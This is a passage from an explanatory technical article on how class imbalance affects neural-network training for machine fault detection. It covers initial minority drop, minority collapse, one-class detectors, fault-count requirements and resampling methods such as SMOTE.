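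An engineer can skip this stage by setting b to −4.6 before training. The network then starts with the right average output but still has to learn to distinguish faults from normal operation.

### The initial drop in minority performance

The bias is only one of a network's many weights. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023) extended the argument to all of them in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*. In their main experiment, with 60 majority examples for each minority example, accuracy on the majority class rose to 100% within the first epoch (one pass through the training set). Accuracy on the minority class fell to zero. They named this fall the minority initial drop.

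Their explanation compares two gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which a change to the weights raises that loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Each class contributes its own part of the total loss, so each has its own gradient, and plain gradient descent follows their sum. A small step of size η changes the minority class's loss by approximately

−η × |g|² × (1 + C·cos(α)),

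where |g| is the length of the minority gradient, C is the length of the majority gradient divided by |g|, and α is the angle between the two. The minority loss falls only if 1 + C·cos(α) > 0.

If the two classes' gradients are equally long, the minority loss falls unless they point in exactly opposite directions. If the majority gradient is 60 times as long (C = 60), the minority loss falls only if cos(α) is above −1/60, so the angle between the gradients must be less than about 91°. Almost any conflict between the classes then raises the minority loss. The output bias is the extreme case. It is a single weight on which the two gradients are directly opposed, so cos(α) is −1, and with C = 99 the bracket 1 + C cos(α) equals −98.

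C starts close to the imbalance ratio, then shrinks as the network learns the majority class and that class's gradient gets shorter. Francazi et al. conclude that imbalance affects training only indirectly, through C, and that the effect fades. A class that is harder to learn can cause the same conflict even in balanced data.

One remedy that follows from the formula is to divide each class's gradient by its own length before adding them, so that C is always 1. This builds on a 1993 algorithm that steps along the line halfway between the two gradients. With gradients computed from the whole training set, normalisation removed the drop. After about 200 epochs, the network was already better than plain gradient descent made it in 3,500.

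In practice, training programs estimate the gradient from small batches of examples, and normalising failed there because it corrects a gradient's length but not its direction. A batch of 64 pump windows contains 0.64 faulty windows on average, and 53% of such batches contain none. If a batch has one faulty window, that window's gradient has to represent the whole class, and it may point in quite a different direction from the class average. Francazi and colleagues calculated that this loss of alignment is inversely proportional to the number of examples of the class in the batch, so at the start of training it is greater for the minority class by a factor equal to the imbalance ratio.

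Enlarging the minority gradient just enough to make up for the lost alignment eliminated the drop, which is good evidence that noise in the gradient's direction was the remaining cause. This correction is too slow for ordinary use because it needs the full gradient every few steps. Batches with equal numbers of examples from each class also prevented the drop.

Mustapha and colleagues found that the pattern was widespread across 30 datasets. Accuracy on the majority class reached at least 99% within three epochs, while accuracy on the minority class usually fell to 0% before recovering. All the networks used Adam, a popular training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so the drop is not limited to plain gradient descent. On three balanced datasets of iris flower measurements, accuracy on both classes improved together.

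Some imbalanced datasets did not show the drop, even though their classes overlapped. In a protein dataset with an imbalance ratio of 111 and about 1,290 minority examples, performance on the minority class improved from the start, only more slowly than on the majority class. A dataset of bacterial proteins with a ratio of just 36 did show the drop, but it had only seven minority examples.

Most of the networks eventually classified nearly all their training examples correctly, but still recognised the minority class less well than the majority class in the test data. Mustapha and co-authors think this happens because a network that learns the minority examples late memorises them instead of learning what they have in common. The study can't establish this, because datasets with high imbalance ratios often also had few minority examples, which makes learning harder whatever the ratio. The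 test sets were also small, and a fifth of a minority class with seven examples is only one or two.

### Why some distinctions take longer than others

With several classes, the delay is longer for some distinctions than for others. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small convolutional network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. The network could tell the two large classes apart by step 40 and separate large classes from small ones by step 150. It did not distinguish the small classes from each other until step 183.

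To explain this order, they built a "small-scale model" that replaces every layer except the last with a freely adjustable list of numbers for each training example. The outputs are the product of two matrices, one holding the last layer's weights and the other holding these lists. Gradient descent adjusts both matrices until their product matches the matrix of labels. The model uses squared error instead of cross-entropy, which makes its equations solvable.

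The label matrix breaks down into independent components, and each represents one distinction between classes. The strength of a component is its singular value σ. If the weights start at a small size e^−δ, the share of a component that the model has learned by time t is

a(t) = 1 / (1 + (σe^2δ − 1) × e^−2σt).

The network learns each distinction between classes along an S-shaped curve. The curve stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly, at a time roughly proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the distinction's singular value. A distinction that involves many examples has a large singular value, so the network learns it early. If R is the imbalance ratio, the singular value for telling two majority classes apart is √R times the one for telling two minority classes apart. The minority distinction therefore takes √R times as long to learn, or about ten times as long when R is 99.

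The table compares the model's predictions for the digit data with the observed steps. The relative times take the first distinction as 1.

| Distinction | Singular value | Predicted relative time | Observed step | Observed relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the large classes | 10.0 | 1.0 | 40 | 1.0 |
| Large from small | 7.4 | 1.3 | 150 | 3.8 |
| Between the small classes | 3.2 | 3.2 | 183 | 4.6 |

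The model predicts the order correctly but not the spacing, especially for the middle distinction. Some mismatch is expected because the real network used cross-entropy and Adam. The digits also affected the timing, since 0 and 1 are easier to tell apart than 2 and 3. The √R rule therefore explains the order better than it predicts training time.

It also applies to diagnosis more than to detection. A model with K classes has K − 1 components, so a model with only "normal" and "faulty" classes has a single component, which cannot be learned before or after another. If a two-class detector misses faults early in training, the cause must be something the small-scale model leaves out, such as the output bias and the features that all windows share.

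### How long the delay lasts

Fairness researchers call it bias amplification when a trained model's predictions favour a group more than its training data do. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) examines how gradient descent causes this. The paper splits the total loss into a majority part and a minority part, and calls a network that minimises only the majority part a stereotypical predictor.

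The researchers proved that, under strong imbalance, each minimum of the total loss lies close to a stereotypical predictor. On an image dataset with a minority class of about 3%, the weights at the minimum and at the stereotypical predictor differed by only 0.6% of their length. Yet training from the stereotypical predictor took 469 epochs to reach the minimum, because the gradients between the two are tiny.

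That starting point was deliberately unfavourable. In a related comparison, a typical run from random weights took about 100 epochs to reach 99% accuracy overall and 140 to reach 99% on the minority class. A run that started from the stereotypical predictor took 600 epochs to reach 99% on the minority class.

Other experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with most of the images of one class removed. The table shows how much longer the reduced class took to reach 90% accuracy, as a percentage of the time the network took to reach 90% overall.

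| Network | Parameters | 1% of the class kept | 10% kept | 30% kept | 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.5 million | 450% | 275% | 166% | 0% |
| ResNet18 | 11 million | 292% | 164% | 113% | 0% |
| ResNet101 | 42 million | 145% | 90% | 64% | 0% |

Larger networks caught up sooner, but none avoided the delay. The minority's share of the data does not determine how long the delay lasts. Bachoc and colleagues tested two other datasets with minorities of about 3%, and the extra training was 45% for satellite images and 416% for census records. All these figures are for accuracy on the training data, so they measure how long a network takes to fit the minority examples, not how well it recognises new ones.

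The training algorithm also affects how much a network favours the majority class. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so weak signals cause small changes. Adam partly evens out the size of the changes across individual weights, and a newer algorithm, Muon, evens it out across the directions in which a layer's weight matrix can change.

*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) analyses a linear model trained with gradient descent and with an idealised version of the Muon optimiser. Gradient descent learned the components belonging to frequent classes faster, while the idealised Muon learned all components at the same speed. Both reached the same solution, so Muon's advantage lasted only until gradient descent caught up. On image data with an imbalance ratio of 20, Muon was more accurate on minority classes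 than two related algorithms, most clearly early in training.

To study how the delay grows as the minority gets smaller, Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, calculated upper limits on the time that training spends in a region where each step benefits the majority, whatever the minority looks like. If the minority's influence on the gradient falls to a tenth, the limit grows a hundredfold for gradient descent and tenfold for idealised versions of Adam and Muon. Upper limits don't prove that one algorithm is faster on a given problem, so the researchers also measured the times in linear regression on two datasets. In theory, the advantage over gradient descent should grow in inverse proportion to the minority's influence (a power of 1). It grew almost that fast on one dataset (0.90) but much more slowly on the other (0.37).

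Their experiments with neural networks support the same conclusion. In a forest dataset, aspen made up 1.6% of the examples and was grouped into a larger class. Early in training, accuracy on aspen was 64% with a version of Adam and 51% with plain gradient descent on batches, while accuracy on the majority was 91% and 88%. But Bachoc's group had found in preliminary tests that, relative to each algorithm's own speed, the same version of Adam and gradient descent needed similar amounts of extra training for the minority. Changing the algorithm probably shortens the delay in learning the minority without removing it.

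### Minority collapse

A different effect appears at the end of training. The last layer of a network with many classes holds one vector per class, and a class's score is the dot product of its vector and the features that the earlier layers compute. If the classes are balanced and training is long, these vectors spread out until every pair is separated by the same wide angle.

Fang, He and colleagues predicted in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) that imbalance destroys this arrangement. Like the small-scale model, their model keeps only the last layer and treats the features as free variables, but it also limits the average squared length of the vectors and features. This limit represents weight decay, a penalty on large weights that many training programs include.

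Because the vectors' lengths are limited, separating two rare classes takes capacity away from separating the common ones, which would reduce the total loss more. As the imbalance ratio rises, the vectors of the rare classes move closer together, and above a certain ratio they become identical. For any input, the network then gives every rare class the same probability. This happens at a lower ratio when weight decay is stronger or there are fewer rare classes.

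Fang and colleagues proved the collapse only for a ratio that tends to infinity, and found the finite threshold by solving the model numerically. They then trained two common types of network on images of clothing and everyday objects for 350 epochs. The rare classes' vectors also merged in these networks, at close to the predicted ratio.

In another experiment, they separated the effect of imbalance from that of scarcity by fixing the number of examples in each rare class at five or six and adding more examples of the common classes. At a ratio of 1,000, accuracy on the rare classes in the test data got worse. So imbalance can do harm by itself, at least when it is extreme. Wheat's group found that the number of faulty examples mattered more than the fault rate, but they compared two-class detectors, in which this kind of collapse can't occur because there is only one minority class.

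Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, that the evenly spread arrangement requires every class to have the same average loss, so a network whose losses stay unequal cannot settle into it. Uneven angles do not by themselves mean wrong predictions, but in the case of collapse they do.

A diagnostic network for the pump may merge cavitation with a leaking seal. It may still detect that something is wrong, but the crew won't know which part to bring. The alarm can also fail, because if the network splits a probability of 0.6 equally among three merged fault types, each gets 0.2 and the network outputs "normal", which has 0.4.

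### What longer training changes

The constant output, the initial drop and the staged order of learning all fade with time. The small-scale model and Vasudeva's linear model each reach the same end state however unevenly they learn. Class weights change the learning speeds in the small-scale model but not its end state.

The fading helps only if training continues for long enough. On the pump data, accuracy stays at exactly 99% while all outputs are below 0.5, so a program that stops after ten epochs without an improvement in accuracy may stop during this plateau. Francazi's group points out a similar problem with the short trial runs that engineers use to choose settings such as the step size. If every run ends during the drop, comparing them shows little about how the settings would perform later. Tracking the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately makes the plateau visible.

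The −4.6 in the log-odds does not fade with further training, because the loss is lowest when the output reflects the fault rate, as long as healthy and faulty pumps produce some of the same readings. A large network can appear to overcome this by memorising its training windows, which pushes their outputs towards 0 and 1 and the training detection rate to 100%, but the readings still overlap in new windows. Minority collapse also persists when training includes weight decay, because the solution that minimises the loss is itself collapsed.

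The imbalance can also have a subtler lasting effect. Training settles where the total gradients of the two classes cancel. If the network can't fit every example, these totals are not zero, and the average minority example's gradient is then larger than the average majority example's by a factor of about the imbalance ratio. This happened with the output bias at p = 0.01, where each faulty window contributed 99 times as much to the gradient as each normal one.

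These differences help an engineer find out why a detector misses faults:

- If the detection rate is near zero even on the training data and the loss is still falling, the network probably needs more training.
- If the detection rate is high in training and low in testing, the network has memorised its few faults.
- If faulty windows get clearly higher outputs than normal ones in both sets but stay below 0.5, the network is mostly reflecting the fault rate.

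### When faults are the majority

The same arguments apply when faults are the majority class. In the training files of the Tennessee Eastman simulation by Rieth's group, 91.4% of the samples are faulty. The fault-rate term is then ln(0.914/0.086), about +2.4, so a network classifies a reading as normal only if normal operation produces it at least 10.7 times as often as the faults do.

In the vibration example with means of 0 and 2, this lowers the level at which p = 0.5 from 1.00 to −0.18. The detection rate rises to 98.6%, but the false alarm rate also rises, to 57%, even though the network has learned the exact probabilities and makes as few errors as possible on data with that mixture.

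The start of training is also reversed. If the outputs begin at 0.5, the gradient for the output bias is 0.5 − 0.914 = −0.414, so b rises, and it would settle at +2.4 if nothing else changed. All outputs soon exceed 0.5, so the detection rate and the false alarm rate are both 100%, and accuracy on normal samples drops to zero. In the condition 1 + C·cos(α) > 0, the faults now have the longer gradient. The noise from small batches now affects the normal class, which has five or six samples in an average batch of 64.

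Minority collapse can likewise affect the normal classes instead of the faults, provided that there are several normal classes and they are rare. For example, if most of the data are faulty and an engineer labels each normal operating mode of a plant as a separate class, those classes are at risk of merging.

For ambiguous readings, a diagnostic network can still favour "normal" even when a detector trained on the same data favours "faulty". The extended Tennessee Eastman simulations have twelve normal samples for each sample of any one fault type, so a diagnostic network's fault-rate term for each fault compared with normal running is ln(1/12), or about −2.5. For a detector, which groups all the faults together, the term is +0.8.

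## How many fault examples are needed, and what works with fewer?

In simulations by Wheat and colleagues, classifiers trained on labelled faults needed roughly 30 to 50 examples of faults to outperform detectors trained only on normal data. With fewer than about 20, the detectors did better. How far these figures apply to a real machine depends on how much the classes overlap, how reliable the labels are and how many kinds of fault there are.

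### The ratio and the count

At a 1% fault rate, a set of 1,000 pump windows contains 10 faulty windows, and a set of 1,000,000 contains 10,000. The imbalance ratio is 99 in both, but the larger set covers far more of the ways faults can appear.

Suppose an engineer estimates the difference in mean vibration between faulty and healthy pumps from n₁ faulty and n₀ healthy readings. If the readings are independent and have a variance of 1 within each class, the variance of the estimated difference is 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, so each class contributes the reciprocal of its number of readings.

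| Faulty | Normal | Imbalance ratio | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 99 | 0.1010 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 99 | 0.0101 |
| 100 | 999,900 | 9,999 | 0.0100 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.0110 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.0200 |
| 10,000 | 990,000 | 99 | 0.0001 |

With 100 faults, collecting 100 times as many normal readings improves the estimate by only 1%. Discarding 90% of the original normal readings makes the estimate 9% worse.

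*Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) proved a similar result for logistic regression, which, like a network's last layer, computes the log-odds as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. As a dataset grows and faults become a smaller share of it, the variance of the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n₁, where n₁ is the number of fault examples, however many normal examples there are. Discarding most of the normal examples does not increase this variance in the limit, provided that the remaining ones still far outnumber the faults and the calculation corrects for the discarded share. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) extends the 1/n₁ result to smooth nonlinear models. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) likewise finds that the number of rare events determines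 the power of tests for whether two variables are related.

These theorems assume independent examples and a model with a fixed number of parameters. A neural network may have thousands of weights for each fault. Also, 100 windows from one damaged bearing contain much less information than one window from each of 100 bearings, so the relevant count is closer to the number of separate faults than to the number of faulty windows.

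The class ratio still determines the −4.6 term in the pump's log-odds, and therefore how many faults score below a threshold of 0.5. An engineer can correct for this afterwards, but the correction adds no information about faults that nobody recorded.

### Overlap, noise and variety

Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, describe an imbalanced problem by three numbers: the imbalance ratio η, the separation Δ between the classes, and κ, the number of examples per input feature. Δ is the distance between the class means in standard deviations, adjusted for correlations between features. If both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, and κ is set to 1, the classifier that makes the fewest errors overall misses this share of the minority class:

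Φ(−Δ/2 + ln(η)/Δ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With η = 99, the formula gives 90% for Δ = 2 and 1.3% for Δ = 6, which matches the vibration example.

The share reaches one half when η = exp(Δ²/2), which is a ratio of 7.4 for Δ = 2, 90 for Δ = 3 and about 3,000 for Δ = 4. A modest increase in separation therefore offsets a large imbalance, so a better-placed sensor may help more than any rebalancing.

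The paper calls ratios beyond this point "catastrophic" and claims that the minority class then becomes undetectable. This is too strong, because the formula gives 50% detection at the threshold and the paper's table has average detection rates of 24% to 34% beyond it. The treatment of κ is also doubtful. The paper multiplies Δ by √κ, which would overstate how separable the classes are when κ is above 1. It also calculates κ from all examples, although Wang's theorem suggests using the minority count.

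Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué also removed minority examples from a balanced genomic dataset. When the majority outnumbered the minority 20 to 1, logistic regression and similar models found almost none of the minority class, compared with 75% to 80% on balanced data. But removing examples reduces the number of minority examples as well as changing the ratio, so the experiment can't show which caused the drop. With 400 training examples, for instance, a ratio of 100 to 1 left only about four from the minority class.

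Two datasets used by Mustapha and colleagues come closer to separating the effect of the number of minority examples from that of the imbalance ratio. The classes overlap about as much in the mammography data as in the bacterial protein data, and the mammography data have a slightly higher imbalance ratio, 42. The protein data had only seven minority examples and showed the initial drop. The mammography data had about 260, and the network learned the minority class slowly but steadily. This agrees with the theory, but a single pair of datasets is weak evidence.

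Intharah and colleagues list noise and small separate groups within a class as further difficulties. Label noise harms the small class most. If technicians mislabel 1% of the pump's 9,900 normal windows as faulty, the training set will contain 99 false faults alongside the 100 real ones. Mislabelling 1% of the faulty windows as normal would add only one wrong example to the normal class.

More varied faults require more examples. If one pump fault in ten is a leaking seal, a random sample of ten faults has a 35% chance of containing no leaking seals, compared with 0.5% for a sample of 50. Synthetic examples made from the recorded faults don't supply a type that is missing from them.

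Some faults may also be missing for a systematic reason. *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance* (2026) considers data in which the chance of recording a minority example depends on its features. For example, a crew that replaces bearings as soon as vibration exceeds a limit will hardly ever record severe damage. The error in the log-odds then differs from one reading to another. If every fault had the same chance of being recorded, the error would be a constant, which is easy to correct.

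Zhao and colleagues describe an index that estimates how much of the difficulty comes from the imbalance. For each minority example, it compares the minority class's share of the nearest neighbours before and after weighting each minority neighbour by the imbalance ratio. On the pump data, a faulty window with one faulty neighbour in five has shares of 0.20 and 0.96, a difference of 0.76. If all five neighbours are faulty, the difference is 0. A high average difference suggests that rebalancing could change many predictions. However, a mislabelled window with no faulty neighbours scores 0.79, so label noise inflates the index.

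### Learning from normal data only

A one-class detector gives each new window an anomaly score that rises the more the window differs from normal examples. The engineer can set the alarm threshold without any fault examples. A threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on held-out normal windows gives a false alarm rate of about 1%, as long as conditions stay the same.

The simplest kind uses the k nearest neighbours (kNN):

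1. Reduce each window to a few features, such as vibration strength and dominant frequency, and rescale them to the same spread.
2. Store the normal windows.
3. For a new window, measure the distance to the kth nearest stored window and use it as the score.

Scoring a window by its distance from its neighbours works badly if normal windows are packed more tightly in some regions than in others. Suppose a pump's normal windows lie about 0.1 apart at low speed and 1.0 apart at high speed. A low-speed window 0.5 from its neighbours is suspicious, but it scores lower than an ordinary high-speed window.

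The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing densities. It divides the average distance from the new window to its neighbours by the average distance from those neighbours to their own neighbours. The exact formula also sets a minimum for each distance, to reduce noise in dense clusters. The suspicious low-speed window has a factor of about 5, while ordinary windows at either speed have a factor of about 1.

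An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input, usually after compressing it. Nishida, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2*, use one as the baseline in a competition to detect machine faults by sound. Their program splits each recording into short frames, measures the energy in 128 frequency bands and joins five consecutive frames into a list of 640 numbers. The network trains on normal recordings to minimise the squared difference between each list ψ and its reconstruction r(ψ). The anomaly score of a recording with K such lists is

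(1/(640K)) × Σ‖ψ − r(ψ)‖².

The method relies on the network reconstructing unfamiliar sounds badly, but sometimes it reconstructs them well. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that an autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct anomalies that lie far from the normal data. For instance, if a pump's flow is normally between 1 and 2 and its motor current is always twice the flow, a linear autoencoder can compress the two readings to one number. It then reconstructs a flow of 100 and a current of 200 without error. A kNN detector would give the same reading a very high anomaly score because it is far from every normal reading.

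### Adding a few labels

XGBOD combines one-class scores with labelled faults. Zhao and Hryniewicki (2019), in *XGBOD*, describe three stages:

1. Run several kinds of anomaly detector on the data, with different settings, and record their scores.
2. Keep the useful scores. One selection rule prefers scores that separate the labelled classes well and are not strongly correlated with those already chosen.
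3. Add these scores to the original features and train XGBoost, a classifier that builds many small decision trees in sequence, on the labels.

The extra features make the classifier's task easier when faults are few. A single split on "distance from normal data" may catch faults in every direction, whereas with only the original features the classifier would need a separate split for each region. XGBOD did better than the competing methods on seven datasets, but the dataset with the fewest outliers had 61, so those tests don't cover a plant with only five recorded faults.

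### Fourteen detectors and a known answer

Wheat and colleagues tested scarcer faults on artificial data from a known distribution. The normal examples form three clusters in a row, and the faulty ones form a shell around the middle cluster, or a ring when there are two features. About 200 small clusters make up the shell, so a few faulty examples reveal little of its shape.

Because the distribution is known, the ideal Bayes detector can score each example by the log of the ratio of its density under the faulty class to its density under the normal class. Its ROC area is about 99% with either two or ten features. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it misses 7.4% of faults with two features and 15% with ten.

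The researchers compared this ideal with 14 detectors: six one-class, four supervised, and four semi-supervised, including XGBOD. They removed the faults before fitting the one-class detectors but used the faults to choose settings such as k, so even these detectors benefited from labels. The training sets had 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The fault rate was 0.5% in the main runs and ranged from 0.05% to 20% in others. Each test set had about 41,000 examples, half of them faulty.

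The table gives the range of the middle 95% of ROC areas, in per cent. The runs with 5 faults had 1,000 training examples, and those with 50 had 10,000. The support vector machine (SVM) fits a boundary with a wide margin between the classes, CatBoost is another decision-tree method, and FT-Transformer is a neural network for tabular data.

| Detector | 2 features, 5 faults | 2 features, 50 faults | 10 features, 5 faults | 10 features, 50 faults |
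|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN (one-class) | 97.4–98.4 | 98.1–98.5 | 95.4–97.5 | 96.9–97.4 |
| LOF (one-class) | 94.2–98.5 | 96.4–98.5 | 94.0–97.6 | 96.7–97.5 |
| XGBOD (semi-supervised) | 95.3–98.2 | 96.8–98.5 | 87.0–96.3 | 96.7–98.1 |
| CatBoost (supervised) | 80.2–98.0 | 97.7–98.7 | 88.4–95.2 | 93.9–96.5 |
| SVM (supervised) | 15.5–94.8 | 97.6–98.7 | 35.5–92.2 | 94.8–97.5 |
| FT-Transformer (supervised) | 71.5–97.3 | 94.0–98.2 | 68.8–88.9 | 85.4–94.1 |

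With five faults and two features, the SVM's area under the ROC curve could be anywhere from 15.5%, far worse than guessing, to 94.8%. With 50 faults, the SVM was among the best detectors. The kNN detector's performance hardly changed, because it does not learn from the extra faults.

The total size also differs between these columns, so Wheat and colleagues ran further simulations that varied the two numbers separately. One-class detectors performed best with up to 20 faults at every training size. By 40 or 50 faults, supervised detectors performed best with two features and semi-supervised ones with ten. Adding normal examples seldom made a significant difference, and most of the exceptions involved the smallest training sets. These comparisons use the best detector of each type in each run, which nobody could pick in advance.

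Detectors with similar ROC areas can miss very different shares of the faults. With ten features and 50 faults, the researchers set each detector's threshold to aim for a false alarm rate of 1%. The ideal detector missed 14% to 17% of the faults, kNN 22% to 26%, the SVM 30% to 52% and FT-Transformer 49% to 73%. XGBOD missed 11% to 25%, but its false alarm rate was as high as 4.1% in some runs.

The figures of 20 and 50 are a rough guide at best. The simulated faults are independent, and the test faults come from the same distribution as the training faults. This favours the classifiers, because a real plant may produce a type of fault no one has seen. But a single well-separated fault type might need fewer examples than the shell did. The study also leaves out TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables that *Beyond Rebalancing* (2025) describes as effective with little data.

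### Choosing a detector with few faults

An engineer doesn't have 41,000 test examples and has to judge each detector on the data available. Wheat and colleagues imitated this with five-fold cross-validation, which trains the detector on four-fifths of the data, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this for each fifth. With five faults in total, each fifth contains one fault, so the detection rate measured on it can only be 0% or 100%.

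With two features and five faults, the SVM's test ROC area ranged from 55 points below its validation score to 22 points above it, while kNN's ranged from 3 points below to 7 above. With 50 faults, both detectors' test scores stayed within about 3 points of their validation scores.

Picking the detector with the best validation score introduces another error, because the winner often scores best by chance. In the same five-fault simulations, the winner's test score ranged from 48 points below its validation score to 2 points above. XGBOD won most often in validation, in 28% of runs, but was not among the five most frequent winners on the test data. With 50 faults, the range narrowed to 4 points below and 1 above. The share of missed faults was even harder to predict than the ROC area. With only five faults, choosing kNN in advance is probably safer than picking the best of 14 detectors by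 validation score.

### New conditions and subtle faults

One-class detectors flag whatever is unfamiliar, including healthy operation under new conditions. For each machine type, the training data of Nishida and colleagues contain 990 normal recordings made under the usual conditions and 10 made under new ones, such as a different speed or load. On one machine type, the autoencoder's area under the ROC curve was 75.6% for distinguishing faults from normal recordings made under the usual conditions. It was 37.9% when the normal recordings came from the new conditions, so healthy recordings usually got higher anomaly scores than faulty ones. The area fell on six of the seven machine types.

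Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, found the same problem in a simulated steel rolling mill. They fitted four detectors, including LOF and an autoencoder, to data from the mill's main product. All four tended to flag new products as well as a bearing failure. The researchers propose detecting the change and adapting a classifier to the new data. An operator then sees which sensors now drive the classifier's predictions and decides whether the mill has a new product or a failure. The method requires some labelled examples from the new condition.

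A detector trained only on normal data can also miss faults that barely change the readings. *On Using Machine Learning to Early Detect Catastrophic Failures* (2026) tested a one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around the normal data, on a marine diesel engine. The SVM missed abnormal behaviour that was close to normal running, and it needed retraining on new healthy data whenever conditions changed. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more of these faults but also raise more false alarms. Labelled faults can help, because a classifier may learn from them that a small change in one sensor indicates a fault while larger changes in others do not.

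### When normal examples are the minority

Wang's theorem also applies with the classes swapped, so when most of the data are faulty, the number of normal examples limits what a classifier can learn. If each of the 157 faulty and 4 normal Case Western recordings counts as one independent reading, the formula 1/n₁ + 1/n₀ gives a variance of 0.256. Adding 157 faulty recordings would reduce it only to 0.253, but adding 16 normal ones would reduce it to 0.056.

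Recording more normal operation is often the easiest remedy. A simulator needs only more computing time, and a test rig needs a healthy bearing and a few more hours of running, with no damage to create or measure. The new recordings should cover other bearings, loads and speeds, since a longer recording of the same bearing at the same load adds little. They should also use the same sensors and mounting as the faulty recordings. Otherwise the network may learn to distinguish the two set-ups instead of healthy and faulty machines.

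Sometimes it is impossible to collect more normal data. Researchers may have only a public dataset from a rig that no longer exists. Nishida and colleagues note that a customer may own a single machine of a new type and have little opportunity to collect varied data before monitoring starts. Some normal states, such as a yearly restart, occur too seldom to record many times, and nobody may be able to confirm that any recording from an old machine is healthy. A one-class detector does not solve this problem, because it depends entirely on normal data. If its training data cover a pump at only four loads, it may treat a fifth as a fault, so the engineer may have to limit monitoring to the loads already recorded.

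## Does resampling the training data help?

Resampling changes the class proportions of the training set by removing, repeating or creating examples. It usually makes a classifier flag more faults at a threshold of 0.5, but in most independent tests it did little to help classifiers rank faulty examples above normal ones. It also tends to make the predicted probability of a fault too high. Weak classifiers benefit the most from resampling.

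### Removing and repeating examples

Random undersampling discards majority examples at random, normally until the classes are equal in size. On the pump data, it keeps all 100 faulty windows and 100 of the 9,900 normal ones. An epoch then takes about a fiftieth of the time. However, 99% of the normal data go unused, and the variance of the estimated difference between the classes doubles.

Random oversampling draws extra copies of minority examples until the classes are the same size. Each faulty pump window then appears 99 times on average, and the training set grows to 19,800 windows. This discards no data, but the copies add no new information, and a large network may memorise the repeated windows.

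Both methods raise the fault rate in training from 1% to 50% without changing the distribution of the data within each class. In the log-odds formula, the fault-rate term rises from −4.6 to 0 and the evidence term stays the same. In the vibration example with means of 0 and 2, the detection rate therefore rises from 9.7% to 84.1% and the false alarm rate from 0.05% to 15.9%. The ranking of the windows by fault score does not change, so the area under the ROC curve stays at 0.92.

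But the predicted probabilities are no longer accurate for a pump with a fault rate of 1%. A window with a vibration level of 2 now gets p = 0.88, although only 7% of windows at that level are faulty.

### Interpolating between faults

SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique of 2002, creates new minority examples instead of copying old ones:

1. Take a minority example xᵢ, called the seed.
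2. Find its five nearest neighbours within the minority class and pick one of them, xⱼ, at random.
3. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1 and create the point xₙₑᵥ = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ).

Suppose two windows from damaged bearings have vibration strengths of 3.0 and 5.0 m/s² and dominant frequencies of 160 and 164 Hz. With λ = 0.25, the new example has a strength of 3.0 + 0.25 × 2.0 = 3.5 m/s² and a frequency of 160 + 0.25 × 4 = 161 Hz. The engineer should first rescale the features to a similar spread, because otherwise the choice of neighbours depends mostly on whichever feature has the largest numbers.

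Balancing the pump data takes 9,800 new windows, or 98 per seed. They lie on at most 500 line segments, because each of the 100 seeds can be paired with only five neighbours. A dozen faults would give at most 60 segments. With five faults or fewer, the standard version can't run, since no seed has five neighbours. Intharah and colleagues had this problem on four of the 110 datasets in their benchmark.

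SMOTE places every new point between two recorded faults, so it never produces a fault more severe than the worst on record. It also understates the variation: if it paired each fault with a random one instead of a near neighbour, the new points would have two-thirds of the variance of the real ones. With many features, such as the 1,200 numbers in a raw pump window, the distances between examples become similar and the choice of neighbour gets closer to random. According to the survey by Intharah and colleagues, Blagus and Lusa (2013) found that on such data SMOTE preserves the class averages, reduces the variability and makes the examples correlated.

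### Readings that no machine produces

Interpolating between two faults works only if the points between them are also faults. Suppose a pump normally delivers 50 litres a second, a blocked inlet reduces the flow to 20, and a burst pipe raises it to 80. The midpoint of the two faulty readings is 50, so SMOTE can add a healthy reading to the training set with the label "faulty". Interpolation can also create readings that are physically impossible. If damage to the inner ring of a bearing produces a dominant frequency of 160 Hz and damage to the outer ring produces 106 Hz, the midpoint is 133 Hz, which no part of the bearing produces.

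Choosing near neighbours reduces the risk of mixing fault types only when each type has enough examples. If a dataset has three examples of a leaking seal, each has only two neighbours of its own type, so three of the five neighbours that SMOTE can pair it with must be different faults. About 60% of the new points made from these examples would mix two fault types. Applying SMOTE to each type separately, with fewer neighbours, avoids this.

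Raw waveforms cause a different problem, because software cuts the signal at arbitrary moments. Two windows can record the same vibration but start at different points of its cycle. If both are sine waves of amplitude 1 with a phase difference φ, the interpolated wave has the amplitude

√((1 − λ)² + λ² + 2λ(1 − λ)cos φ).

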